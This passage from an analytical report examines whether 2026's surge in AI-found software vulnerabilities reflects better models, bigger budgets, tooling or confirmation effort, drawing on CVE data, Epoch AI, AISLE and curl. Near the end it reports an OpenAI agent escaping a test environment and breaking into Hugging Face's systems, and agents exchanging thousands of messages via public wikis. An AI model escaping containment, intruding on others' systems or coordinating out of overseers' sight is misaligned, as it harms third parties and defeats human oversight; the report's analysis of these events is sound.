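N₁ and N₂ are the numbers of confirmed flaws from an earlier and a later search. The letters on the right stand for the effects of a more skilful model (m), a bigger budget (b), more or different software (s), better supporting tools (t) and more effort on confirming reports (c). Published counts give only the product of these effects, not the size of each one.

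Suppose a company spends $10,000 on every search for software flaws, and the number it finds has doubled every six months as models improved. Its last search found 20, so the next, six months later, should find 40. This time the company spends $100,000 and finds 200. The model is still on trend, because it would have found 40 flaws for $10,000, and the larger budget accounts for the rest. Spending ten times as much found only five times as many flaws because longer searches keep turning up the same ones. An analyst who credits the model with the whole result will count the fivefold difference as 2.3 extra doublings and put the model 14 months ahead of trend.

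Knowing both budgets wouldn't be enough to separate the effect of a better model from that of more spending, because the answer also depends on how quickly the count grows with the budget. If the count is proportional to B^ε, where B is the budget, tenfold spending multiplies the count by 10 when ε is 1, by about 5 when ε is 0.7 and by about 3.2 when ε is 0.5. The rise from 20 to 200 would then imply no improvement in the model, a twofold improvement or a roughly threefold improvement, respectively. Companies rarely publish enough for outsiders to estimate ε.

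The number of confirmed vulnerabilities can be far smaller than the number of initial findings. Help Net Security's *Google’s AI security agents found 100+ critical software vulnerabilities* describes a tool that Google's security firm Mandiant has run for ten months. The tool has produced tens of thousands of findings, which have so far led to 12 CVE records, and another dozen flaws are being disclosed. Some of the remaining findings are probably false or trivial, and others may be in private code, where flaws would never get a CVE record.

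### A year of public records

The broadest evidence comes from Lbath and colleagues, who compared 2026 with earlier years using more than 300,000 records from CVE, the public catalogue of disclosed flaws.

| Measure | 2025 | 2026 |
|---|---|---|
| CVE records, January to October | 39,638 | 89,749 |
| Records that name an AI system as finder | 268 (whole year) | 2,290 (January to October) |
| Share with a Critical or High severity score | 46% | 56% (July to October) |
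| Different finders credited, January to October | 3,987 | 10,326 |
| Share of credits that went to first-time finders | 51% | 70% |

The monthly number of records nearly quadrupled from 4,302 in January to 16,949 in October. Some growth was normal. Greig (2026), in *Google*, reports that submissions to the US government's vulnerability database rose 263% between 2020 and 2025, and that those for the first three months of 2026 were a third higher than a year before. Most of the unusual growth therefore came after March, when Mythos Preview and GPT-5.5 arrived. Anthropic also began paying for searches on a large scale then, so we can't tell from the timing how much of the growth came from better models and how much from the paid searches.

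The increase occurred in every class of flaw and at about two thirds of the largest organisations that issue CVE records. Six of those organisations accounted for two thirds of the increase: GitHub, VulnCheck, Oracle, the Linux kernel, Chrome and Microsoft.

In each quarter of 2026, between 2.4% and 2.8% of vulnerability records credited an AI system as the finder, and these records account for only about 4% of the increase over 2025. Lbath and colleagues treat the figure as a lower bound because most records don't mention any tool.

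It is puzzling that the share stayed steady. If AI caused most of the growth, and finders credited it as often as before, the share should have risen sharply while the monthly total nearly quadrupled. Other kinds of discovery may have grown just as fast, but it seems more likely that the growth came mainly from organisations that don't say which tools they used. A company that scans its own code has little reason to credit the scanner, and records that software makers issued for their own products rose 2.8-fold, compared with 1.6-fold for those from third parties such as outside researchers.

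The number of vulnerabilities in software makers' own records never grew more than 1.3-fold in a year between 2019 and 2025. Growth at that rate would account for only a sixth of the 2026 increase. Language models are the obvious explanation for most of the rest. But the rest also reflects cheaper models, more users and bigger budgets, so it doesn't measure how much the models improved.

#### Severity, age and new finders

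Part of the rise in severity continues an earlier trend. With the mix of issuers held constant, the share of records with a Critical or High score rose by 4 points a year, from 38% in 2023 to 46% in 2025, then reached 57% in July to October 2026. Records that name an AI system were about as likely to have one of these scores as other records from the same issuers. AI may still have caused the faster rise, since it probably found many of the flaws in those other records too, but the comparison gives no direct evidence of this.

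Old flaws give a stronger hint. Lbath and colleagues looked at severe flaws that had been in the code for at least ten years. Where they could date the code, monthly reports of these flaws from July to October were 6 to 11 times the 2025 rate. Most of that increase followed the overall rise in records, but old flaws' share of the dated records also grew by 6 to 9 percentage points. Outside the Linux kernel, they could date only 2 to 3% of records.

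Much of the surge seems to come from more people searching. In 2026, 70% of credits went to finders with no earlier credit since 2018. That share had fallen every year from 2022 to 2025. Better models probably drew in many of these finders by making the work possible for people with little experience. This effect of model skill is indirect, since ten thousand finders would find more flaws than four thousand using the same model.

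#### Fixes and attacks have not sped up

Fixing vulnerabilities took about as long as before. The Zero Day Initiative, which passes researchers' reports to software makers, gives them 120 days to release a fix. In a sample of 1,417 of its cases, the median time to a fix was between 96 and 119 days in every year from 2016 to 2026. The latest quarter had a median of 148 days, the longest in the series, but it contained only 28 fixed cases. In 2026, Chrome's developers took a median of 36 to 45 days to fix bugs reported by outsiders, and 16 to 26 days when the report named an AI system.

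If software makers handled far more flaws at the same speed, they must have put more work into checking and fixing them, or automated more of it. This means c rose along with the other factors in the product. The small team behind the data-transfer tool curl is one example. Its lead developer, Daniel Stenberg, writes in *curl up 2026 summary* (2026) that security reports were arriving at twice the 2025 rate, more than one a day, and that he was spending nearly all his working time on them.

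Maintainers also seem more likely to fix flaws that were checked before being reported. Of the flaws that Anthropic had reported by November, maintainers had fixed 25% of those that an outside firm had reviewed first and 5% of those that Anthropic had sent directly. Lbath and colleagues warn that such groups also differ in severity and age, so the review may not explain the gap. Bulk reports had low fix rates even before language models were involved. Between 2019 and 2023, an automated system that tests the Linux kernel got 26% of its reports fixed within 90 days.

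Attacks did not come sooner after disclosure. The US cybersecurity agency CISA keeps a list of flaws that attackers have used. Among those it listed within 90 days of the CVE record, the median delay was 2 to 5 days in every year from 2022 to 2026. Lbath and colleagues suggest that defenders may have kept up with a larger number of more severe flaws, or that attackers may not yet be using AI on a large scale, and the records fit both explanations.

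### Epoch AI's case for doubt

In its June 2026 review, Epoch AI accepted that Mythos Preview was far better than earlier models at developing exploits, but questioned how much better it was at finding flaws on a fixed budget. Epoch's count of high- and critical-severity flaws at 21 notable organisations was 142% above the 2025 baseline in April and 262% above it in May, a spike that coincided with the model's release.

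The spike also coincided with Project Glasswing, which gave Anthropic's partners up to $100 million in credits to use the model. Anthropic's search of OpenBSD in April cost a few hundred dollars per finding. At $500 each, a tenth of the credits would pay for 20,000 findings, twice the number of serious flaws that the partners had reported by May. An older model might have needed more money per flaw, but nobody budgeted that much for searching with an older model.

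#### Small models and selected code

Epoch AI's second reason for doubt was a test by AISLE, a start-up with its own AI system for finding flaws. According to Fort's *AI Cybersecurity After Mythos*, the company isolated the code containing flaws that Anthropic had showcased and gave it to eight small, cheap models. All eight recognised a 17-year-old flaw in the operating system FreeBSD, including a model that uses only 3.6 billion parameters at a time and costs 11 cents per million tokens. Only one of the eight fully explained a 27-year-old flaw in OpenBSD, and another judged the code to be sound.

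Finding a flaw in a selected function is much easier than finding it in a whole program, where the harder job is to avoid flagging the thousands of functions that have no flaws. Fort says the test did not measure the ability to find flaws in whole programs. *Are Mythos cyber capabilities overstated*, an essay on the arguments of Mythos sceptics, objects that the models also received very detailed context, including hints.

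Two days after publication, AISLE tested that too, because a reader had found that one of the small models still reported the FreeBSD flaw in the repaired code. AISLE gave six models the faulty and repaired versions three times each. They reported a flaw in all 18 runs on the faulty code, but also in 12 of the 18 runs on the repaired code, and only one model was right every time.

A false-alarm rate that high would make a full search impractical. Suppose a program has 10,000 functions and five of them contain a flaw. A model that catches all five but raises a false alarm on two thirds of the others would also produce more than 6,600 false reports. The rate should be lower on ordinary code, which looks less like a known flaw than a repaired function does. But even a 1% rate would produce about 100 false reports alongside the five real ones.

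Fort answers that a good system around the model filters out such errors, and AISLE has a record to support this. AISLE says it has found flaws in whole programs since mid-2025, including 15 in OpenSSL that have CVE records, and that it got its best results with models from developers other than Anthropic. Fort reports in *"Mythos" at Home, and It's Called AISLE* that AISLE found three more flaws in FreeBSD after Anthropic had finished scanning it with Mythos Preview, and that FreeBSD's security team confirmed them.

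AISLE has an obvious interest in concluding that the system matters more than the model. Its record is still good evidence that supporting tools (t) can make up for a lot of model skill. The record doesn't show how much, because a search that finds three flaws Mythos Preview missed could still have found far fewer overall, and the budgets are unknown.

#### One flaw in curl

Epoch AI's third reason was the result from curl, whose code is among the most heavily checked in the world. In early May, someone with access to Mythos Preview ran it on about 178,000 lines of curl's code and sent Stenberg the report. The report called all five of its findings "confirmed" vulnerabilities, but curl's security team accepted only one, which was of low severity. Epoch AI counts the other four as false positives, although the team judged one of them an ordinary bug.

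Stenberg concluded that the excitement about the model was "primarily marketing". He acknowledged that it might be slightly better than earlier tools, or much better on other programs. Several earlier tools, including AISLE's and OpenAI's, had scanned curl over the previous eight to ten months. Their scans led to fixes for 200 to 300 bugs, probably a dozen or more of which received CVE records.

The comparison is unfair, as Stenberg points out, because the tools that ran first could find the easy bugs. Epoch AI concludes more boldly from the result that earlier AI systems seem to have already found everything Mythos Preview would have found in curl.

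Even if that is true, curl still had flaws to find. Later in May, Stenberg reported twelve confirmed vulnerabilities awaiting the next release, a record for the project. The one from Mythos Preview was due in the same release, so other people had found about eleven. Many of those who report flaws to curl now use AI, though he doesn't say which models. One scan with a restricted model therefore found far fewer flaws than many researchers using various tools, as one would expect if the amount of searching matters a great deal. Repeated scans with Mythos Preview would be needed to tell whether the model or the single attempt limited what it found.

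### What the replies establish

Epoch AI also described Mythos Preview's strengths, mainly its precision. The model is so good at developing exploits that it can often check for itself whether a suspected flaw is real, so it sends people fewer false reports. Cloudflare, one of the companies that tried it, noticed this, as did Stenberg, who found barely any false positives among the twenty or so ordinary bugs in the curl report.

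Higher precision can raise the number of confirmed flaws even if the model is no better at spotting them. Suppose a maintainer has time to check 20 reports a week. If 20% are real, the maintainer confirms four flaws; if 90% are real, the maintainer confirms 18. That is 4.5 times as many for the same budget and human work. The gain comes from the model, although it looks like a gain in confirmation. Mythos Preview could therefore bring a large practical benefit even if the doubts about its skill at discovery are correct.

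Precision doesn't measure importance, though. In another AI review of curl, 41 of 45 findings identified real problems, but Stenberg called their severity trivial and considered leaving the programme.

This is why it would matter if Epoch AI were right that Mythos Preview is also better than older models at ranking flaws by severity. Cloudflare and Palo Alto Networks both reported that the model could combine several minor bugs into a serious attack, which showed them which minor bugs to fix first. But maintainers rated far fewer flaws as high or critical than the model had, so even if it ranks flaws better than older models did, it may still overrate the severity of many.

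Defenders of Mythos Preview also point to flaws it found that had survived decades of human review and automated testing. These discoveries are impressive and show that AI can beat the older methods, but they don't show that Mythos Preview beat older AI. By February 2026, Claude Opus 4.6 had also found decades-old flaws, and some of the flaws AISLE discovered in OpenSSL were more than 25 years old.

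### Google's comparison of AI-found flaws with the rest

Google's security researchers tried to measure whether AI finds different kinds of flaws by comparing those it had probably discovered with all others disclosed between January and August. They published the comparison on 30 September in *Vulnerability Discovery and Exploitation Trends in the AI Era* (Google Threat Intelligence Group, 2026). Mascellino's *AI-Found Vulnerabilities More Likely to Enable RCE, Google Says* (2026) gives the main results.

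| | Probably found by AI | Other flaws |
|---|---|---|
| Let an attacker run code on the machine from a distance | 50% | 26% |
| Low risk | 39% | 69% |
| Medium risk | 58% | 28% |
| Remainder | 3% | 3% |

AI-found flaws were about twice as likely to allow remote code execution, one of the most serious consequences a flaw can have. But the two groups' risk ratings differed only in the shares rated low and medium. If the remaining flaws were rated higher than medium, they were equally rare in both groups.

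Google thinks the pattern largely arises because researchers tend to aim their agents at critical infrastructure instead of scanning everything. A flaw in such software is more likely to be serious, whoever finds it. Lbath and colleagues compared AI-credited records only with others from the same issuers, and found about the same share rated Critical or High in both groups. The two studies used different severity ratings, so they can only be compared roughly, but the result is what we would expect if the choice of software explains much of the difference Google found.

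The same caution applies to Google's count of high-risk flaws, which rose from 131 in January to 350 in August. Woollacott (2026), in *Vulnerability disclosures are rocketing, but AI is changing the types of flaw*, reports that Google attributes the increase to a larger number of affected companies and to companies disclosing many flaws at once, both of which could happen without a better model.

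Google found that attackers used an average of 18 newly exploited flaws a month from January to August, up from 10.5 in 2025. Zero-days rose only from 8 a month to 11, although there were 22 in August. Google attributes most of the overall growth to attackers turning already published flaws into working attacks more quickly. This skill, exploit development, was already the one with the strongest evidence for a jump. CyberScoop's *AI-assisted security tools are finding more bugs* reports an analysis by the security company VulnCheck, which found that flaws discovered by AI were neither more nor less likely than others to be exploited in the first half of 2026.

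### A test that would separate the causes

A controlled comparison would need to test several models on the same software with the same budget, using reviewers who don't know which model produced which report. It would supply the two numbers missing from the example at the start of this section, in which the invented company published only 20 and 200.

| | $10,000 budget | $100,000 budget |
|---|---|---|
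| Older model | 20 | **100** |
| Newer model | 40 | 200 |

In this example, the number of discoveries doubles down each column, where only the model changes, and rises fivefold along each row, where only the spending changes. Running the searches again with the supporting tools swapped would measure the tools' effect in the same way. Each search would need to be repeated several times to even out luck.

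Blind confirmation matters because judgments about flaws are partly subjective. Curl's team needed hours to decide on five findings, and maintainers' severity ratings often differ from those produced by models. A reviewer who knows that a report came from a famous model might look harder for a reason to accept or reject it.

The overlap between models would also give a rough idea of how many flaws they all missed. If one model finds 30 flaws, another finds 40, and 12 are the same, the second model has caught 12/30, or 40%, of the first one's flaws. If it also catches 40% of all flaws, the program contains about 40/0.4, or 100. The true number is probably higher, because both models will tend to find the easy ones.

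Some published work meets part of this standard. AISLE's *System Over Model* reports testing a scanner with six models on both faulty and repaired code, but that first check used flaws the company already knew about. Irregular's comparison of GPT-5.6 Sol and GPT-6 Astra used the same real targets, but its overall scores combine discovery with exploit development. Later models could be tested on the same frozen copy of a large program if its flaws stayed out of their training data, but this is hard to arrange because the maintainers have to publish the fixes.

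## What does vulnerability discovery tell us about other skills?

Whether a jump in finding software flaws points to jumps in other skills depends on what caused it. If it came from general improvements in reasoning, other skills that rely on reasoning should have improved too. If developers trained their models to find flaws, or if the work suits language models unusually well, the jump is poor evidence of a similar one in chemistry or diplomacy.

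### The by-product claim

Anthropic made the strongest version of the claim when it announced Mythos Preview. Carlini and colleagues wrote that the company had not explicitly trained the model to find or exploit flaws, and that these abilities "emerged as a downstream consequence of general improvements in code, reasoning, and autonomy".

AISI drew a similar lesson a few weeks later, when OpenAI's GPT-5.5 reached about the same level. The Decoder's *GPT-5.5 matches Claude Mythos in cyber attack tests* reports that AISI concluded cyber skill is a by-product of broader gains. Digital Watch's *GPT-5.5 ranks among strongest models in UK cyber evaluation* is more cautious, reporting AISI as saying that if the skill is a by-product, further increases could follow quickly.

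The timing supports the claim. Two rival companies reached the same level within weeks of each other, which is easy to explain if their models' general ability had been rising in parallel. But the companies could also have started working on the same skill at about the same time.

AISI calculated from METR's data that time horizons on software tasks had doubled every 4.2 months since late 2024, close to its own estimate of 4.7 months for cyber tasks. The two skills overlap, so this is weak evidence that different skills improve together.

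Claude Opus 5 provided a better test in July 2026. Anthropic described it as a general-purpose model "not specifically trained for cyber tasks" and attributed any cyber skill to general gains. Yet in Anthropic's test on open-source programs, the model found flaws 79.4% of the time, compared with 80% for Mythos 5, according to Quartz (2026). It was much worse at exploiting them, producing 4 working exploits compared with Mythos 5's 13. SecurityWeek reports that Anthropic describes this gap as deliberate, because it avoided training the model directly on offensive tasks.

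So discovery looks much more like a by-product than exploit development does. But both models may have found nearly everything the test allowed them to find, so they could differ in ability despite their equal scores. Also, a model that learns to program learns to find and fix bugs, so Opus 5 probably had a good deal of relevant practice even without any cyber training. Its result is therefore little evidence of a broad jump.

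### What the developers trained for

Both companies had trained earlier models to find flaws. In autumn 2025, Anthropic assigned a small research team to make Claude Sonnet 4.5 better at finding and patching vulnerabilities, saying it didn't want to rely on general progress alone. Sonnet 4.5 matched or beat the larger Claude Opus 4.1 on many cyber tasks at a lower price. The team avoided work that clearly favoured attackers, such as advanced exploitation.

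Anthropic's statement about Mythos Preview doesn't rule out that the model benefited from this earlier work, for instance through training data that the company kept. If it did, the claim that these skills emerged purely as a by-product would be weaker for vulnerability discovery than for exploit development. The Opus 5 result suggests the reverse.

OpenAI's *Introducing GPT‑5.3‑Codex* (February 2026) describes the model as the first the company had "directly trained to identify software vulnerabilities". GPT-5.5 came out a few months later and may have received similar training, so its strong results can't show that cyber skill arises without such training.

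But direct training didn't produce a jump by itself. Irregular's *Model Evaluation* found GPT-5.3-Codex "materially similar" to the two models before it. The model scored 72% on short tasks in finding and exploiting flaws, but completed no scenarios on CyScenarioBench, which tests long attacks. It kept losing track of the attack between stages and failed to adapt when an early assumption proved wrong. Later models that did well on the benchmark must have largely overcome these general weaknesses in planning, which counts in favour of Anthropic's explanation.

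OpenAI's own tests of GPT-5.3-Codex show how uneven a single release can be.

| Test | Skill | Previous model | GPT-5.3-Codex |
|---|---|---|---|
| OSWorld-Verified | Using desktop programs | 38.2% | 64.7% |
| Capture-the-flag challenges | Hacking exercises | 67.4% | 77.6% |
| SWE-Bench Pro | Programming | 56.4% | 56.8% |
| GDPval | Office and professional work | 70.9% | 70.9% |

The previous model is GPT-5.2-Codex, except on GDPval, where it is GPT-5.2. The score on the hacking exercises rose while the scores for programming and professional work stayed almost the same, so the higher hacking score did not indicate a broad improvement.

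While training Claude Opus 4.7, its first release after Project Glasswing began, Anthropic also experimented with ways to "differentially reduce" the model's cyber abilities, ITPro reports. Zvi Mowshowitz, in *Opus 4.7 Part 1*, judged the model better than Opus 4.6 overall but similar in cyber skill. A developer may therefore be able to improve a model generally while holding one skill back, at least for a while, which would mean that general ability and cyber skill are fairly loosely linked.

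One cyber skill, evasion, has barely improved. GPT-5.3-Codex scored 53% on Irregular's evasion tasks in February, and GPT-5.6 Sol and GPT-6 Astra later did no better, though they far outscored it on CyScenarioBench. If Irregular kept the evasion tasks the same, the general gains that greatly improved another part of hacking did not help with evasion.

### Why the work suits language models

The former vulnerability researcher Thomas Ptacek offers a different explanation, which is that finding flaws is close to an ideal job for a language model. In February 2026, Axios' *Anthropic's new model is a pro at finding security flaws* (2026) reported that Opus 4.6 had found more than 500 zero-days, and many programmers online dismissed the story as advertising. Simon Willison (2026), a software developer who follows the field closely, quotes Ptacek's reply that this might be the most "LLM-amenable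 software engineering problem" of all. Ptacek gave several reasons:

- Most flaws follow known patterns, and there is a huge public record of them.
- The work forms a closed loop, in which the model tries something, sees how the program reacts and tries again.
- It is a search, so a model can fail in thousands of places and still succeed if it is right in one.

Carlini and colleagues' account of Mythos Preview supports this. Most of the flaws they described were errors in how programs handle memory. They focused on these partly because existing tools can distinguish real memory errors from false reports almost perfectly, so the results that impressed people most came from a kind of flaw that is unusually easy to check. They could also run many copies of the model at once on different parts of a program.

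In *Vulnerability Research Is Cooked* (2026), Ptacek estimates that researchers had been spending 20% of their time on computer science and 80% on enormous jigsaw puzzles, which AI agents now solve for anyone who asks. He also reports that the person he considers the smartest researcher he knows agreed that agents would find flaws in nearly everything, but expected those flaws to be variations on well-documented themes. Many techniques have never been written down, and it was unclear whether agents could work them out. If they can't, fields where experts pass on their knowledge mostly by word of mouth would benefit much less.

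Ptacek's reasons explain why this skill advanced early, but not why it advanced so much in 2026. The public record and the checking tools had existed for years, so the models or their training must have changed. The two explanations are therefore compatible. General ability may have been rising in many fields, with the effects appearing first where results are easiest to check.

#### How cheap checking brings a threshold closer

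A little arithmetic shows how large this effect could be. Suppose each attempt costs a, checking it costs c, and a share p of attempts succeed. The average cost of one confirmed result is

(a + c) / p.

Say an attempt costs $20 and a confirmed result is worth $10,000. If a computer can check each attempt for practically nothing, the work pays for itself once 0.2% of attempts succeed. If each check requires a $4,980 laboratory experiment, half of the attempts must succeed. A model could improve equally in both fields and become useful years earlier in the field where computers can do the checking.

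### Four kinds of work

The table applies the two explanations to four kinds of work. The predictions in the last two columns are inferences from each argument, not findings.

| Work | Checking a result | Trying again | Prediction if general gains matter most | Prediction if cheap checking matters most |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Vulnerability discovery | Automatic for many crashes; hours of expert time for severity | Under $20 a run in Anthropic's OpenBSD search | Improves along with programming and reasoning | Jumps early |
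| Mathematics | Automatic for a formal proof; slow for a written one | A few hours of computing | Improves in the same releases | Jumps early, especially where proofs can be formal |
| Laboratory science | Days to months of experiments | Uses up materials and staff time | Hypotheses and plans improve in the same releases; discoveries follow later | Lags, except where simulations can replace experiments |
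| Strategic judgment | Years, and luck can hide a bad decision | Usually impossible | Advice improves in the same releases, though few people can measure it | Lags furthest |

The first two rows can't separate the explanations, because both predict large gains, so OpenAI's mathematics results don't favour either one.

The same is true of cryptanalysis, the search for weaknesses in codes, which lies between mathematics and security. Willison (2026), in *51 posts tagged “ai-security-research”*, describes how Anthropic's researchers used Mythos Preview to find mathematical flaws in HAWK, a proposed digital signature scheme, and in a weakened version of the widely used AES cipher. Neither finding affects today's systems in practice. The model worked for 60 hours at an estimated cost of $100,000, and the researchers intervened mainly to keep it from stopping early or settling for something easy.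 This is an impressive extension of the model's skills, but cryptanalysis also has a large literature and results that experts can test.

Laboratory science and strategic judgment are the informative cases, but there is little evidence about either. Anthropic treats Opus 5 as able to help with known chemical and biological weapons but not with novel ones. Less than two months later, OpenAI gave GPT-6 Astra its highest risk rating for cybersecurity. These assessments are only weak evidence that biology lags behind cybersecurity, because the two companies set their thresholds separately and one may be much harder to cross than the other.

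METR's finding that models remain weaker at tasks that require judgment favours the explanation that models improve faster at skills whose results are easy to check, though their judgment may still be improving as fast as their other skills.

The lack of any clear acceleration in optimisation suggests that easy checking doesn't fully explain sudden improvement either. Developers may also find ways to make difficult checks easier, for example by training a second model to grade the first one's work. In *An AI state of the union* (Lenny's Newsletter, April 2026), Willison called it an open question how many other fields of knowledge work suit agents that test their own output. The answer matters more to whether many skills could improve at once than any further result on software flaws.

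### Who saw it coming?

Official expectations before 2026 were modest. Fox writes in *5 Takes on Mythos* that the 2025 International AI Safety Report discussed cyber risks from AI in largely hypothetical terms, and that only the 2026 edition covered real incidents. Fox adds that sceptics in those years answered each new result by saying that it was only a benchmark or that nobody had seen any real-world effect.

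Anyone who followed the tests could have seen signs. Anthropic reported in June 2025 that models without special cyber training could carry out multistage attacks on networks of dozens of computers if they had the right tools. A month later, it noted an especially large improvement with Claude Opus 4.

The clearest public warning came that December in OpenAI's *Introducing GPT‑5.2‑Codex* (2025), which described three sharp jumps in a row on one of the company's main cyber tests, each with a new model, and said OpenAI expected the pattern to continue. OpenAI was already planning as though each new model might reach "High", the second-highest level on its risk scale. Less than two months later, it rated the next model High as a precaution. The announcement also attributed jumps in specialised fields such as cybersecurity to general progress, four months before Anthropic said the same about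 Mythos Preview.

Ptacek's forecast was bolder. On 30 March 2026, eight days before Anthropic announced Mythos Preview, he wrote that improvement "won't be a slow burn, but rather a step function", and that agents would transform exploit development within months. None of the veteran researchers he consulted disagreed with the forecast's direction. But Ptacek may have known more than most outsiders, because he had just interviewed Nicholas Carlini, who was then testing models at Anthropic and was later listed first on its report on Mythos Preview.

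Other evidence from the same weeks suggested the opposite. In February, Irregular saw no real progress from GPT-5.3-Codex. In March, Anthropic wrote that Opus 4.6 was far better at finding and fixing flaws than at exploiting them, a gap that Mythos Preview largely closed a month later. Earlier results gave good warning that cyber skill was rising fast, but not that exploit development would improve suddenly in April.

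People also underestimated how quickly other developers would catch up.

| Forecast | Made | What happened |
|---|---|---|
| Anthropic: another company would need 6 to 18 months to release a model with similar cyber skills | April 2026 | GPT-5.5 came close within weeks |
| Fox: open-weight models would need 1 to 2 years to match Mythos Preview | Spring 2026 | GLM 5.3 came close on exploit tests in August |
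| Ptacek: Chinese open-weight models would match the leading models of March in 9 months | March 2026 | GLM 5.3 did better than Opus 4.6 on an exploit test after about 5 months |

The first forecast comes from Axios' *OpenAI isn't far behind Mythos' hacking powers*. The last outcome is based on an Anthropic test, quoted by Willison, in which GLM 5.3 took full control of a program in 4% of trials, Mythos Preview did so in 6%, and Opus 4.6 never did. All three forecasts predicted slower progress than occurred, but three are too few to show a general bias. Only the first is about closed models, and the other two depend on tests of a single skill.

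#### The surprise at OpenAI

The most quoted statement about sudden jumps comes from a member of OpenAI's Agent Security team who posts as @joedaroo. Willison's page of posts on AI and security research quoted it on 28 September 2026, and Rocket Drew of The Information confirmed the person's identity. The employee wrote that it would be an understatement to call the team "surprised at the jump and suddenness of the capabilities of our models". The employee said the jumps had come faster than a company can change its systems and culture, and urged other organisations to check whether they could cope with a similar surprise.

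The statement was about a series of incidents. In July, an OpenAI agent had escaped from a test environment and broken into the systems of Hugging Face, a company that hosts AI models. Other agents had exchanged thousands of messages through public wikis. The employee listed "swarming" and "message boards" alongside cyber skills, so the surprise was also about how agents worked together, which few benchmarks measure.

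Two OpenAI employees had warned top executives about weak security months earlier, according to *OpenAI ignored employees who warned it wasn’t doing enough about security* (2026), a New York Times report published in The Straits Times. Executives told them that the tests had to go ahead as fast as possible so the models could come out on time.

Security specialists outside the company were less surprised too. Several told Axios, in *AI agents have a history of escaping tests* (2026), that they had seen agents leave their test environments before. Ptacek thought an open-weight model from 2025 could have escaped this way with the right software around it. He thought the event was surprising only to people who had assumed OpenAI's test environments were more secure.

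If Ptacek is right, the incident was mainly a failure of containment and is poor evidence of a jump. An employee responsible for agent security also has an obvious reason to stress how sudden the change was. Still, the statement is useful evidence about preparation, because in December OpenAI had publicly predicted further jumps, and its security staff were still not ready for them in July.

Fox worries that the same thing could happen in biology, where there are good arguments that AI will have little effect on risk in the short term. Similar arguments about cybersecurity sounded defensible until Mythos Preview. The arguments about biology could still hold, because experiments are slower and more expensive than searching code. But tests in cybersecurity showed sharp jumps before 2026, and laboratory science has few comparable tests.
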